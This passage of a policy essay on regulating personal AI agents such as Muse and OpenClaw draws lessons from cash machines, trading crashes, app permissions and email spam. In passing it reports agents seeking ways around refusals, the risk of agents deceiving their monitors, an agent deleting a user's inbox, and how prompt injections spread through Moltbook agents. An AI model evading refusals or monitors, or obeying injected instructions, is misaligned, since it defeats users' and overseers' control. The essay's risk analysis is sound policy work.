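All of these rules work best on a firm like Meta. They work less well when a user runs both OpenClaw and an open-weight model on her own computer, because no firm sells her the service, holds her logs or can switch the agent off. If she connected OpenClaw to a model on Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers instead, the model's developer could at least close her account.

Much of the law deliberately does not cover her. British consumer law regulates businesses' dealings with consumers, and she is not a business. Data protection law exempts purely personal or household activity. The AI Act places no duties on people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, and it exempts much free, open-source software. Nobody wants to inspect every home computer, and these exemptions were sensible when private use mostly affected the user, but her agent can affect many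 other people by sending 5,000 emails overnight.

She loses some of this protection if she uses the agent for business. Under the CMA's guidance, a shopkeeper who lets OpenClaw answer customers is responsible for what it tells them, even though somebody else wrote the software. Criminal law and negligence also apply to private users, so a victim who can identify her may sue, or the police may investigate. Before any harm occurs, however, a regulator can see little and often has nobody to contact.

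The law could put duties on the people who distribute an agent's parts. It could require the foundation that maintains OpenClaw to ship it with the sandbox switched on, and require sites that host skills to remove malicious ones. Both rules would protect users who want a safe agent but don't know how to set one up. A user who wanted an unsafe agent could still change the settings or install an older copy. Restricting the release of powerful models would reach further, but it would also keep them from researchers and small firms, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded.

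Regulators can do more through the businesses such an agent has to deal with. Banks can cap its payments whatever software it runs. Email services can limit how many messages an account sends, and a gym can fix its website so that members can cancel only their own reservations. These measures don't require anyone to find the agent's owner. They are weakest against an agent that spreads its work over many services, each of which receives only a few ordinary requests.

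How much this gap matters depends on who uses it to get around the rules. Suppose 10,000 people want an agent to file false complaints for hotel refunds. Rules force providers to block such requests, and 9,500 people give up, but the other 500 set up their own agents. If the 9,500 would each have filed one false complaint a year, and the 500 each file one a week, the rules prevent 9,500 complaints a year and leave 26,000. The numbers are invented, but a rule that reaches 95 per cent of users may prevent much less than 95 per cent of the harm, because the people who most want to escape it will take the most trouble to do so. Hotels could still spot guests who complained every week, but for hacking or harassment, where one determined person can do serious damage, public rules on providers are not enough to support premise 5.

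### Whether early rules protect large firms

Rules that apply mainly to providers may also favour the biggest ones. Suppose that testing, legal advice and reporting cost £2 million a year whatever a firm's size. A provider with ten million users pays 20p per user, while a start-up with 20,000 users pays £100. The start-up might close or sell itself to a larger rival, even if its agent was safer. Meta can also handle weeks of discussion with four regulators more easily than a company with six employees can.

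UK Finance (2025) opposes premature new rules on agents and wants regulators to address only specific points of real uncertainty. Its members, mostly established banks and payment firms, have their own reasons for caution, since new rules might make them pay for agents' mistakes. The general point is still sound, because a detailed rule written for agents that click through websites could be useless in two years if most agents use protocols instead.

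Busch accepts that acting too early is a risk but thinks acting too late is a greater one. The EU's main laws on large platforms came after a few companies had become dominant, which made intervention difficult and costly. The same could happen with agents. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* warns of lock-in if people cannot move their data, preferences and an agent's memory to another provider. A lack of rules can also hurt newcomers. A small firm may not dare to launch a shopping agent if it cannot tell whether the contracts would be valid or who would pay for mistakes.

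How a rule affects new competitors probably depends on the kind of rule. A rule that lets users take their agent's memory elsewhere helps them, and so does a clear rule on who pays for an unauthorised purchase. Registration with a short form costs little, but a licence that takes a year to get could ruin a new firm. Busch wants duties to depend on how an agent works, with lighter rules for an agent that asks for confirmation at every step than for one that buys things on its own. That is fairer than exempting small firms altogether, because an agent with access to someone's inbox can do the same damage whatever the size of its provider.

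## What earlier technologies show

Few powerful technologies were safe when they first went on sale, but societies have since brought many of them under reasonable control. Optimists expect the same to happen with personal agents. Whether they are right depends on how closely agents resemble earlier technologies, so it helps to know what worked before, how long it took and who was harmed in the meantime. Bank cards, automated trading, smartphone apps and email are useful comparisons because each let software move money, data or messages without a person watching.

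### Cash machines

According to the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), Federal Reserve rules required American banks to refund cash withdrawals that customers said they had not made, unless the bank could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks insisted that their cash machines did not make mistakes. They told customers who complained that they were lying or confused, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them.

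The American rule led to little abuse, as false claims cost the average bank about $15,000 a year. British banks spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud. In *Security Economics*, Anderson recalls that the economist Hal Varian explained this as moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. British banks could blame their customers, so they grew careless and spent their security budgets badly.

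The banks also learned very little from complaints. Bank staff committed many of the thefts, and they tended to use cash machines near the victim's home. The banks argued that a computer fault would have produced withdrawals all over the country, so they took the local pattern as evidence that customers had been careless with their cards. They kept no central record of complaints from which they might have discovered their mistake.

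In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million cash machine transactions made each day. Hundreds of customers were suing the banks by then, and the litigation raised the estimate more than fortyfold, to one in 34,000. Anderson, who was advising the customers and so had a reason to favour a higher figure, guessed one in 10,000, or 300 a day.

Anderson notes in *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems* that British banks later limited most customers' losses to £50. Since 2009, British law has required payment firms to prove that a customer authorised a disputed payment. The provider of a personal agent is currently more like a British bank in 1992, because it holds most of the evidence in a dispute.

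### Automated trading

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell several per cent in a few minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Federal regulators traced it largely to one investment firm's program, which was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts in proportion to recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The fall in futures stopped when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

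About five weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved automatic trading pauses for individual shares. That November it adopted the market access rule, which requires a broker connected to an exchange to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond pre-set financial limits. The broker's chief executive must certify those controls every year. Brokers had to comply with the main parts of the rule from July 2011.

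A year later, the rule failed to prevent an expensive accident at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that a technician missed one of eight servers when installing new software. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the switch that turned it on. Knight had since moved the counter that the function used to detect when an order was complete, and had not retested the function.

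On the morning of 1 August 2012, the server received 212 small customer orders and kept sending out trades long after it had filled them. It made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors, because it helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10 per cent.

Knight had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 automatic emails mentioning the old function, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. Engineers then tried to fix the fault by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which turned on the old function there as well. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, the first under the rule.

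Knight was easy to identify and had to pay for its own mistake, so it had strong reason to be careful, but its controls failed anyway. One failure doesn't make the rule useless, since it may have prevented other accidents that nobody heard about. But Knight's $2 million limit, like a spending limit that a user has only typed to her agent, was not enforced automatically, and software can do a lot of damage while people are still working out what is wrong.

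### Smartphone apps

Apple opened its App Store in July 2008 and reviewed every app before selling it. Even so, for four years an approved app could copy an iPhone owner's whole address book without asking. In February 2012 a programmer noticed that Path, a small social network, was uploading its users' contacts to its own servers. Apple promised to require permission, and did so in an iPhone software update that September. The following February, Path agreed to pay the FTC $800,000 over data it had collected from children, and to submit to privacy assessments for 20 years.

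Android phones asked for permission from the start, but until October 2015 most owners had to accept everything an app requested or do without the app. In a 2012 study, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17 per cent of participants paid attention to these requests when installing an app. Later versions of Android asked about each kind of data when the app first needed it, and let people refuse some kinds and still use the app. This was better, though people could still tap "allow" without thinking.

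Permissions worked mainly because the phone enforced them. If the owner refuses, the phone's software doesn't give the app her contacts, even if the developer wants them. Apple and Google could also add this protection to millions of phones with one update. They took years to do it because the harm was invisible. Phones behaved normally when apps copied contacts, and someone discovered the copying only by inspecting the network traffic.

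A personal agent is harder to restrict in this way. An agent that answers its owner's email needs her contacts, which a torch app doesn't, and permission to read them doesn't control what the agent later writes or to whom. Meta also has a conflict of interest, because it makes both Muse and Sentinel, the system that decides what Muse may do, whereas Apple didn't own Path. OpenClaw's users have to set up such restrictions themselves.

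### Email

The basic standard for sending email dates from 1982, when most users were researchers. It let senders put any address in the "From" line without registering or proving who they were. Sending a message cost almost nothing, so spammers could make money even if nearly everyone ignored them. In 2008, researchers who had infiltrated a spam network tracked about 350 million messages advertising a pharmacy and counted 28 attempted purchases.

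The US CAN-SPAM Act, in force since January 2004, requires commercial senders to use honest headers and let people unsubscribe. The law works against a shop with an address and a reputation, but a criminal who sends spam through other people's infected computers can ignore it. Congress also asked the FTC about a national do-not-email list. The FTC advised against one in June 2004 because it couldn't enforce the list without a way to verify senders, and spammers might use it to find working addresses.

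Filtering helped much more. A large email service receives copies of the same campaign in millions of inboxes, so it can recognise the pattern and block the rest without knowing who sent them. Google says Gmail blocks more than 99.9 per cent of spam, phishing and malware. Banks were another place to intervene. A 2011 study found that three banks handled the payments for 95 per cent of the medicines, software and fake luxury goods advertised in the spam it examined.

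Sender authentication took longest. Standards that appeared between 2006 and 2015 let an email service check whether a message really came from the domain in its address, but many senders didn't adopt them. In February 2024, 42 years after the original email standard, Google and Yahoo began to require authentication from anyone sending large volumes of email. Authentication shows only which domain sent a message, so a fraudster can still pass the check by registering a domain.

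Nearly half of all email is still spam, although most people see little of it. Targeted fraud is harder to filter. In 2024 victims reported to the FBI that they had lost about $2.8 billion to criminals who used email to pose as colleagues, suppliers and others they trusted. Agents may make filtering harder still, because they can write a different message tailored to each recipient.

### The conditions for control

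Several conditions recur in these histories. Other people could identify the technology's operator, or a gatekeeper could stop the technology. Somebody noticed the harm, and somebody who could fix the fault had to pay for the harm. People also had time to learn from their mistakes before the damage grew too large. Personal agents meet some of these conditions better than others.

| Condition | Agents run by a provider, such as Muse | Self-hosted agents, such as OpenClaw |
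|---|---|---|
| Identifiable operator | The provider is known, but a website may not recognise its agent | Often missing when an agent uses ordinary accounts |
| Gatekeeper | The provider can change or stop every copy | Banks, websites and model developers can each block some actions |
| Visible harm | Users notice deleted email, but rarely an inflated price | The same, and strangers may never learn that an agent harmed them |
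| Liable party able to fix the fault | The provider can fix it, but may not have to pay | The user may have to pay, but often can't fix it |
| Time to learn | Muse has been public for three months | OpenClaw is a year old, and people can keep running unsafe versions |

For provider-run agents, liability is the easiest condition to improve. A legislature could put the burden of proof on providers, as US rules did on banks, which would give providers a reason to find errors that only they can count. The experience with cash machines suggests that this could improve security even if providers spent no more on it. Knight's accident shows that relying on liability alone is risky, especially when an agent can act thousands of times before anyone responds.

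Self-hosted agents are more like email, because banks and websites can block some of the agents' actions without finding the owners, just as Gmail can block a message from an unknown sender. But Gmail's spam filter draws on data from millions of inboxes, while the Australian gym could see only its own bookings.

### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the strongest general version of the argument from precedent. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will decide how AI changes society, and that this will take decades. They don't mean that AI is trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

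"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. Invention can be fast while the other steps remain slow. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came about 40 years later, after they had redesigned their factories around electric power and retrained their workers. A similar delay with AI would give people time to find and correct problems.

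Narayanan and Kapoor also think control is easier than it sounds. They see many options between approving every action and trusting the AI completely, including audits, monitoring, limiting the AI to the access it needs, and automatic cut-offs like those on stock exchanges. They expect companies to want such controls because AI that makes too many errors is bad for business, and they think regulators can fill the gaps. To prevent misuse, they would rely less on training the model than on defences elsewhere, such as email filters that stop phishing whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

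Their best example is the self-driving car. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had a poor safety record and had to sell its self-driving business. Their counterexample is social media, where competition encouraged companies to neglect safety. They explain the difference partly by how easily people can trace the harm. A car crash happens in an obvious place and involves a car with a known manufacturer, but it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm made someone's life worse. Cars have also had a century of safety standards, though in the early decades people did not expect manufacturers to be responsible for safety.

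A personal agent that wipes an inbox is like a car that crashes, while one that picks a hotel because it pays a commission is more like a recommendation algorithm. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that market forces should work much better in the first case.

### Whether agents spread too fast

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from November 2025, sets out where Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. The project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* had already replied to them at length, arguing that they look too much at cautious institutions, when the most aggressive adopters set the pace. A hospital may spend years choosing software to predict sepsis, but doctors can use ChatGPT without waiting for their hospital, and one survey found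 that 76 per cent of them were already using it to help with clinical decisions.

The spread of personal agents supports this reply. Meta says that more than 10 million people set up Muse in its first six weeks, and none of them needed a committee's approval. Within four months of OpenClaw's first release, Chinese officials were warning state employees not to install it on office computers. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that AI would be harder to regulate if people adopted it too quickly for regulators to intervene, but in 2025 they had seen no example of such rapid adoption in consequential tasks. Managing a person's bank card and inbox seems to be a consequential task.

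They could answer that setting up an agent is not the same as relying on one. Ten million people are less than 3 per cent of the population of the US and Canada, and far fewer use Muse every week. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) even called the way people adopt generative AI boring. Hours of use are probably the right measure for predicting economic change, but access matters more for safety, because an agent that has done very little work can still delete an inbox in one evening.

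Narayanan and Kapoor also expected an AI system to prove itself on less critical tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. Many OpenClaw users skipped this stage. Summer Yue tested her agent on a small inbox for weeks, but the tests did not reveal the fault that later led it to delete her real emails. Building trust gradually is sensible, but it works only if the early tasks resemble the later ones.

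### Whether agents are capable enough to matter

A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* says Narayanan told an interviewer he would significantly revise his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Muse arguably meets that test, at least for errands such as shopping and travel.

Narayanan has kept his position, though he allows that AI capable of improving itself might change things. In a July keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology under the title *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he reported that agents' accuracy had risen dramatically over about 24 months while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability, as he uses the term, includes how predictable an agent's failures are. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time may always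 succeed at seven kinds of task out of ten, or it may fail unpredictably at any of them. A user can safely delegate the seven kinds of task in the first case but has to check everything in the second.

Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes situations, and being fully automated. Muse fits this description, since it is general-purpose but waits for the user at the payment page. An OpenClaw agent with its prompts turned off and a card attached has all three. Narayanan is probably right that this is a bad idea, but people can still do it.

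### Whether the comparison fails for software that makes choices

In the earlier histories, thieves and spammers adapted to new controls, but the technology itself did not. A cash machine doesn't look for a way around a refused withdrawal, and Knight's server repeated the same mistake until somebody stopped it. Software practitioners have reported that agents sometimes do look for a way around a refusal.

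The AI Futures Project accepts that control is useful while AI is close to human ability, but expects it to fail against much more capable systems. Ordinary computer security assumes that defenders can trust their own tools. Gmail users, for example, don't worry that the spam filter is working against them. An intelligence agency can't assume the same of its staff, so it has to consider their loyalty as well as its physical security. The AI Futures Project thinks that very capable AI will require the same concern about loyalty, and that controls mainly give people time to address it.

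The two sides disagree less about today's personal agents than their titles suggest. So far, most of the trouble has come from people failing to set or enforce limits, as at Knight, rather than from agents defeating a bank's spending cap. But precedent is a poor guide to agents that could reliably deceive their monitors, because no earlier technology could do that.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also become more specific about where institutions need to change. In May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they pointed out that attackers can use AI without waiting for slower organisations to adopt it. They want governments to invest in resilience, so that schools, hospitals and small businesses can better withstand attacks and recover from them, and they admit that governments have done little of this. By November, *The missing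 quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) expected AI to keep improving quickly and called for serious reform of the institutions meant to keep society stable. Large companies paid for much of the filtering that made email usable, but a small gym can't afford to build its own defences against agents.

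## Large numbers of agents acting at once

A small gym could probably deal with one agent that cancels strangers' reservations, but a thousand of them would ruin its booking system. Premise 6 is that what is true of each agent is also true of many acting together. This can be false even if every agent passes its tests, because testing one agent at a time doesn't show whether they will all fail on the same day, or what happens when they all try to get the same thing.

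### One flaw in a million agents

Suppose a million agents each make a serious error, such as paying the wrong person, on one day in 100,000. If the errors are independent, an average of ten agents err each day, and more than 20 err on only about one day in 600. Banks can sort out ten mistaken payments, and the provider can study them and improve the agent.

Now suppose all million agents share one model and one flaw, which only a rare event triggers, such as an unusual change to the way banks write account numbers. The average is still ten errors a day, but all million agents err on the same day, about once every 274 years. No bank has enough staff to handle that many errors at once. The provider would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing no errors in the first three years, so these agents would probably appear safer than agents that err independently, even though they are more dangerous.

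Real agents fall between these cases. Most of the agents Staufer and colleagues studied relied on one of three model families, but each provider adds its own tools and rules, which makes the agents' errors less alike. Providers can also limit the damage from a new fault by sending each update to a few users first, but this doesn't limit the damage from a fault that has been in every copy since the start.

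Agents with different models and owners can still fail for the same reason. Most agents on Moltbook, the social network for agents, run on OpenClaw. Every 30 minutes they fetch a file of instructions from Moltbook's server and follow it. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) compared activity before and after changes to these instructions. Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the file to tell agents not to post just because it had been a while. Posts fell from about 33,900 a day to 17,600. The comparison covers only four days after the change, and something else may have contributed. Still, anyone who broke into that server could have given new orders to tens of thousands of self-hosted agents at once.

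Shared errors can also affect people who don't use an agent. Hadfield and Koh explain that shopping agents' mistakes will distort prices unless the market is large and the mistakes are independent and cancel out on average. If half a million agents overrate the same hotel chain, its prices will rise for everyone.

### Congestion

Agents can also cause trouble without making any mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people each need a hotel room in a city with 12,000 rooms. If each person's agent books two refundable rooms to keep its user's options open, the first 6,000 agents take every room. The other 4,000 users find nothing until those agents cancel their spare rooms just before the trip. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with five agents sharing a server, where individually reasonable requests can add up to more than the server can handle.

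Better reasoning doesn't necessarily help agents coordinate. In the El Farol Bar problem, people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't full. If they all predict a quiet night, they all go and the bar fills up. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that agents built on language models coordinated no better than people or simple programs. Agents can also use too little of a resource, according to *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026).

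Using a variety of models would reduce the risk of a shared flaw, but it may make congestion worse. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) found that a mix of models increased overload when a shared resource was scarce, but helped bring overload close to zero when the resource was plentiful.

Ordinary rules can prevent a lot of congestion. Hotels can charge a deposit, and a travel site can limit each customer to one refundable room a night. An agent could get around the limit by using several sites, unless the sites shared an identifier for the agent or its user.

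### Prices and escalation

Sellers will have agents too, and these may keep prices high without any agreement between sellers. Suppose two hotels share 100 guests a night at $200 each, and each guest costs a hotel $120. Each hotel makes $4,000 a night. If one cuts its price to $180 and takes all the guests, it makes $6,000 a night until the other matches the cut, and then each makes $3,000. A manager who expects the other hotel to take a month to respond will be tempted to cut. If the other hotel's software responds within an hour, the hotel that cut its price gains about $80 and then makes $1,000 a night less than before, so neither hotel tries it.

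Hadfield and Koh review experiments in which independent pricing programs settled on prices above the competitive level. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites research in which agents built on language models did the same, or divided up a market, without being told to. There is also some evidence from real markets. After pricing software became common at German petrol stations in 2017, margins rose at stations that adopted it and had nearby competitors. In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted it.

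A rule forbidding each agent to fix prices wouldn't help much, because competition law mainly covers agreements and these programs make none. Buyers' agents might help more. If they check every hotel in town, a hotel that lowers its price attracts guests faster, though competitors can also see the cut sooner.

Users can trap each other in a similar way. Suppose 100 people apply for a flat, and one of them pays $20 for an agent that writes better applications. The others do the same to keep up. Together they have spent $2,000 competing for the same flat. Each person's decision to pay may still be sensible, because people with stronger agents got better deals in Anthropic's Project Deal.

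Hadfield and Koh describe a possible solution. In theory, programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in situations where people wouldn't trust each other, because each program can check that the other will keep the agreement. Two users could then tell their agents to bargain reasonably with any agent that has the same instruction. But a language model's behaviour is much harder to predict from its code than a simple program's, and many users would rather keep their instructions private.

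### Microsoft's simulated market

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Microsoft, built a simulated market to study such effects. They created up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and gave each an agent. If a customer wanted crispy flautas, outdoor seating and live music, for example, the customer's agent searched for suitable restaurants, messaged their agents to get offers, and paid for one. The team ran each experiment five times and scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price, counting the value as zero unless the purchase met all of the customer's requirements.

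When the customers' agents received the three best matches at the start, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse with an ordinary search. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most of the agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

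The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues report that responding first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors.

One customer who takes the first acceptable taco loses very little. But if most customers' agents do this, a restaurant gains more from answering a second sooner than from better food or lower prices, and restaurants that invest in food will lose business to those that invest in fast software. The experiment didn't test this last step, because its businesses couldn't learn or change their strategy. Its customers were invented, and the exact figures are out of date because the models are from 2025. A provider could probably fix this bias by making its agent wait for several offers, which would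 benefit its own users even if no other provider did the same.

### How much of Moltbook was the agents' own doing

Moltbook offers evidence from outside the laboratory. Within days of its launch in January 2026, agents there appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism, declared war on humanity and invented a secret language. If they had done this unprompted, it would show that groups of agents can behave in ways that testing agents one at a time would miss.

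People probably prompted most of the agents' activity on Moltbook. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) looked for human prompting in the timing of posts. OpenClaw wakes its agents on a schedule, so an agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will disturb the pattern. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15 per cent had regular timing, 55 per cent had irregular timing and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six widely shared stories to their first posts and found that none came from a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts, apparently run by one person, wrote about a third of all comments.

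Li's figures are rough, partly because an agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night will post irregularly even if nobody tells it what to write. Li also tried to check the method against a 44-hour shutdown of the site, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the human-directed or the autonomous agents came back first. Shambaugh cited an estimate that people produced 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity, which probably comes from this work. If so, the figure is a share of the accounts Li classified, not of activity.

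Researchers don't agree on how many people were behind the agents. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues, who looked only at agents linked to an account on the social network X, found that nearly every X account had just one agent. But 71 per cent of those accounts had no biography and only the default picture, so one person could have opened many of them.

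Even an agent that posts on schedule is largely following other people's instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so a harmful post may reflect the owner's intentions. Moltbook's own instructions also mattered. Its agents rarely voted for each other's comments, although the site's documents encouraged it. When Moltbook added voting to the steps agents carried out on each visit, the share of comments with a vote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

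The agents did influence each other somewhat. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 of them, found that threads with hostile early posts had more conflict in later replies, though agents usually dropped out of a quarrel instead of escalating it. This pattern could also arise if some topics attract hostility from the start. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, studied 30,076 regularly active agents over almost five months. Each agent's posts became more repetitive, and the agents became slightly more alike. Agents whose owners gave them varied material and stepped in when they got repetitive tended to stay more original. Lai and colleagues interviewed only 11 owners and surveyed 53, so the owners may not have caused this.

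People also used Moltbook to spread prompt injections, which appeared in 2.6 per cent of the content according to one count that Li cites. That count doesn't measure how many agents obeyed. Suppose 50 agents read each injected message and 3 per cent of them obey and repost it. Each compromised agent then compromises 1.5 more on average, so ten of them lead to about 580 new ones in the tenth round. If only 1 per cent obey, the average falls to 0.5 and the attack dies out. A modest improvement in each agent can therefore protect the whole group. But if most agents share a model, a message that fools one may fool nearly all of them.

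### Gradual disempowerment

The most ambitious argument against premise 6 concerns society as a whole. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose influence over the world even if every AI did as it was told. The argument has six steps:

1. The economy, the state and culture mostly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
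2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems need them. Wages make up about 60 per cent of US output, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse an order.
3. If AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves little if the company can do without the strikers, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content.
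4. Some institutions already reward conduct that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems can't be relied on to correct each other. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, it gains power over them.
6. The losses therefore reinforce each other, until people can no longer influence what happens or, in the worst case, secure food and shelter.

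Most of the third step concerns AI at work and in government, which personal agents affect only a little. But personal agents do replace people as customers and complainants. When a guest complains to a hotel clerk about an unfair fee, the clerk may waive it or tell the manager that guests hate it. If the guest's agent settles the matter with the hotel's agent in a second, she may still get her money back, but nobody at the hotel has to listen to her complaint.

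Kulveit and colleagues support the second step with the example of states funded by oil revenue, which often pay less attention to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Norway is a partial counterexample. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive when a state loses one reason to listen to its citizens, but Norway still needed its people to work, serve in the army and run the government.

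In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument treats technology as the main force in history and people as bystanders, and that its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas real societies also resist. Jedlička expects protest movements, reversals and major conflicts, perhaps before the most capable AI arrives, because people respond to what they think is coming. The open-source projects that banned AI contributions are a small example of this.

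Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people may notice and object, but expect firms and countries that hold back to lose out to those that don't. This argument is somewhat persuasive for companies in close competition, but much less so for, say, a town council. Jedlička's objection gives a reason to think a smooth, unnoticed decline is less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

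People might lose power even if they still own the companies and receive the profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landowners, who were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to the new industrialists. Many people also own very little to begin with.

### What cheap bargaining could do for people

Kulveit and colleagues list AI delegates that faithfully represent people's interests as a possible remedy. Some economists are more hopeful about such agents. In 1960 Ronald Coase argued that if people's rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, they can settle many disputes through deals that benefit everyone involved. In practice, bargaining usually costs too much.

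Suppose a bar could earn an extra $600 by staying open late, and its 200 neighbours, who have a right to quiet, would each accept the noise for $2. The bar could pay each of them $2.50, or $500 in all, and everyone would gain. But if each deal takes $5 worth of people's time, bargaining costs $1,000 and the bar closes early. If agents can make each deal for ten cents, bargaining costs $20 and the bar stays open.

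In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Peyman Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce the cost of searching, negotiating and making contracts, but warn of congestion and of sellers finding new ways to obscure prices. Séb Krier, who has worked on AI policy at Google DeepMind, suggests in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that personal agents could negotiate over nuisances such as noise, which people now leave to general rules because they can't bargain with everyone affected.

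Easier bargaining leaves some problems unsolved. If the bar needs every neighbour's consent, the last one to agree can demand $90, and an agent may be better at such tactics than a person. The result also depends on who has which rights. If the bar had the right to make noise, the neighbours would have to pay it to close, and those who couldn't afford to would be kept awake. Easier searching also has limits. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which agents that only roughly represent their users look for partners among an unlimited number of people. When enough different qualities matter in a partner, the users would do better to meet just two people themselves.

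The case is stronger for disputes with large companies. If contesting a wrongful $60 charge takes three hours of a customer's time, worth $75, she will sensibly give up, and the company knows it. An agent that needs only five minutes of her time makes the complaint worthwhile. Agents could also pool their users' bookings, which might reveal a bias towards hotels that pay commission. But the company can use its own agent to keep politely rejecting complaints. The customer may then be no better off unless she can take the dispute to a regulator or court.

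### Evidence that would tell them apart

Both accounts predict obedient agents, satisfied users and a growing economy, so none of those can settle the question. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output, the share of large companies' decisions that AI makes, and how hard laws are for people to understand. More specific measures would suit personal agents:

| What to measure | If agents strengthen people | If people are losing influence |
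|---|---|---|
| Prices, after fees and commissions | Users pay less for the same room | Providers and platforms keep the savings |
| Complaints | Companies drop the charges that people dispute most | Companies automate their replies and keep the charges |
| Dependence | Users switch agents and manage during an outage | Users approve whatever the agent proposes and can't manage without it |
| Politics | Officials change policies when many people object | Officials receive more objections and respond to fewer |

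Researchers could start on the first two rows now. Muse reached some countries months before others, so they could compare refunds and hotel prices in places with and without it. If the AI AGENT Act passes, they could also compare platforms just above its threshold of 50 million customers with those just below. An improvement in refunds would be good evidence that agents help consumers, but little evidence about the larger claim that governments will stop needing their citizens. The share of income that goes to workers is a better guide to that claim. It has stayed near 60 per cent in the United States for more than a century. If it began to fall steadily, people might already have less power to do anything about it.
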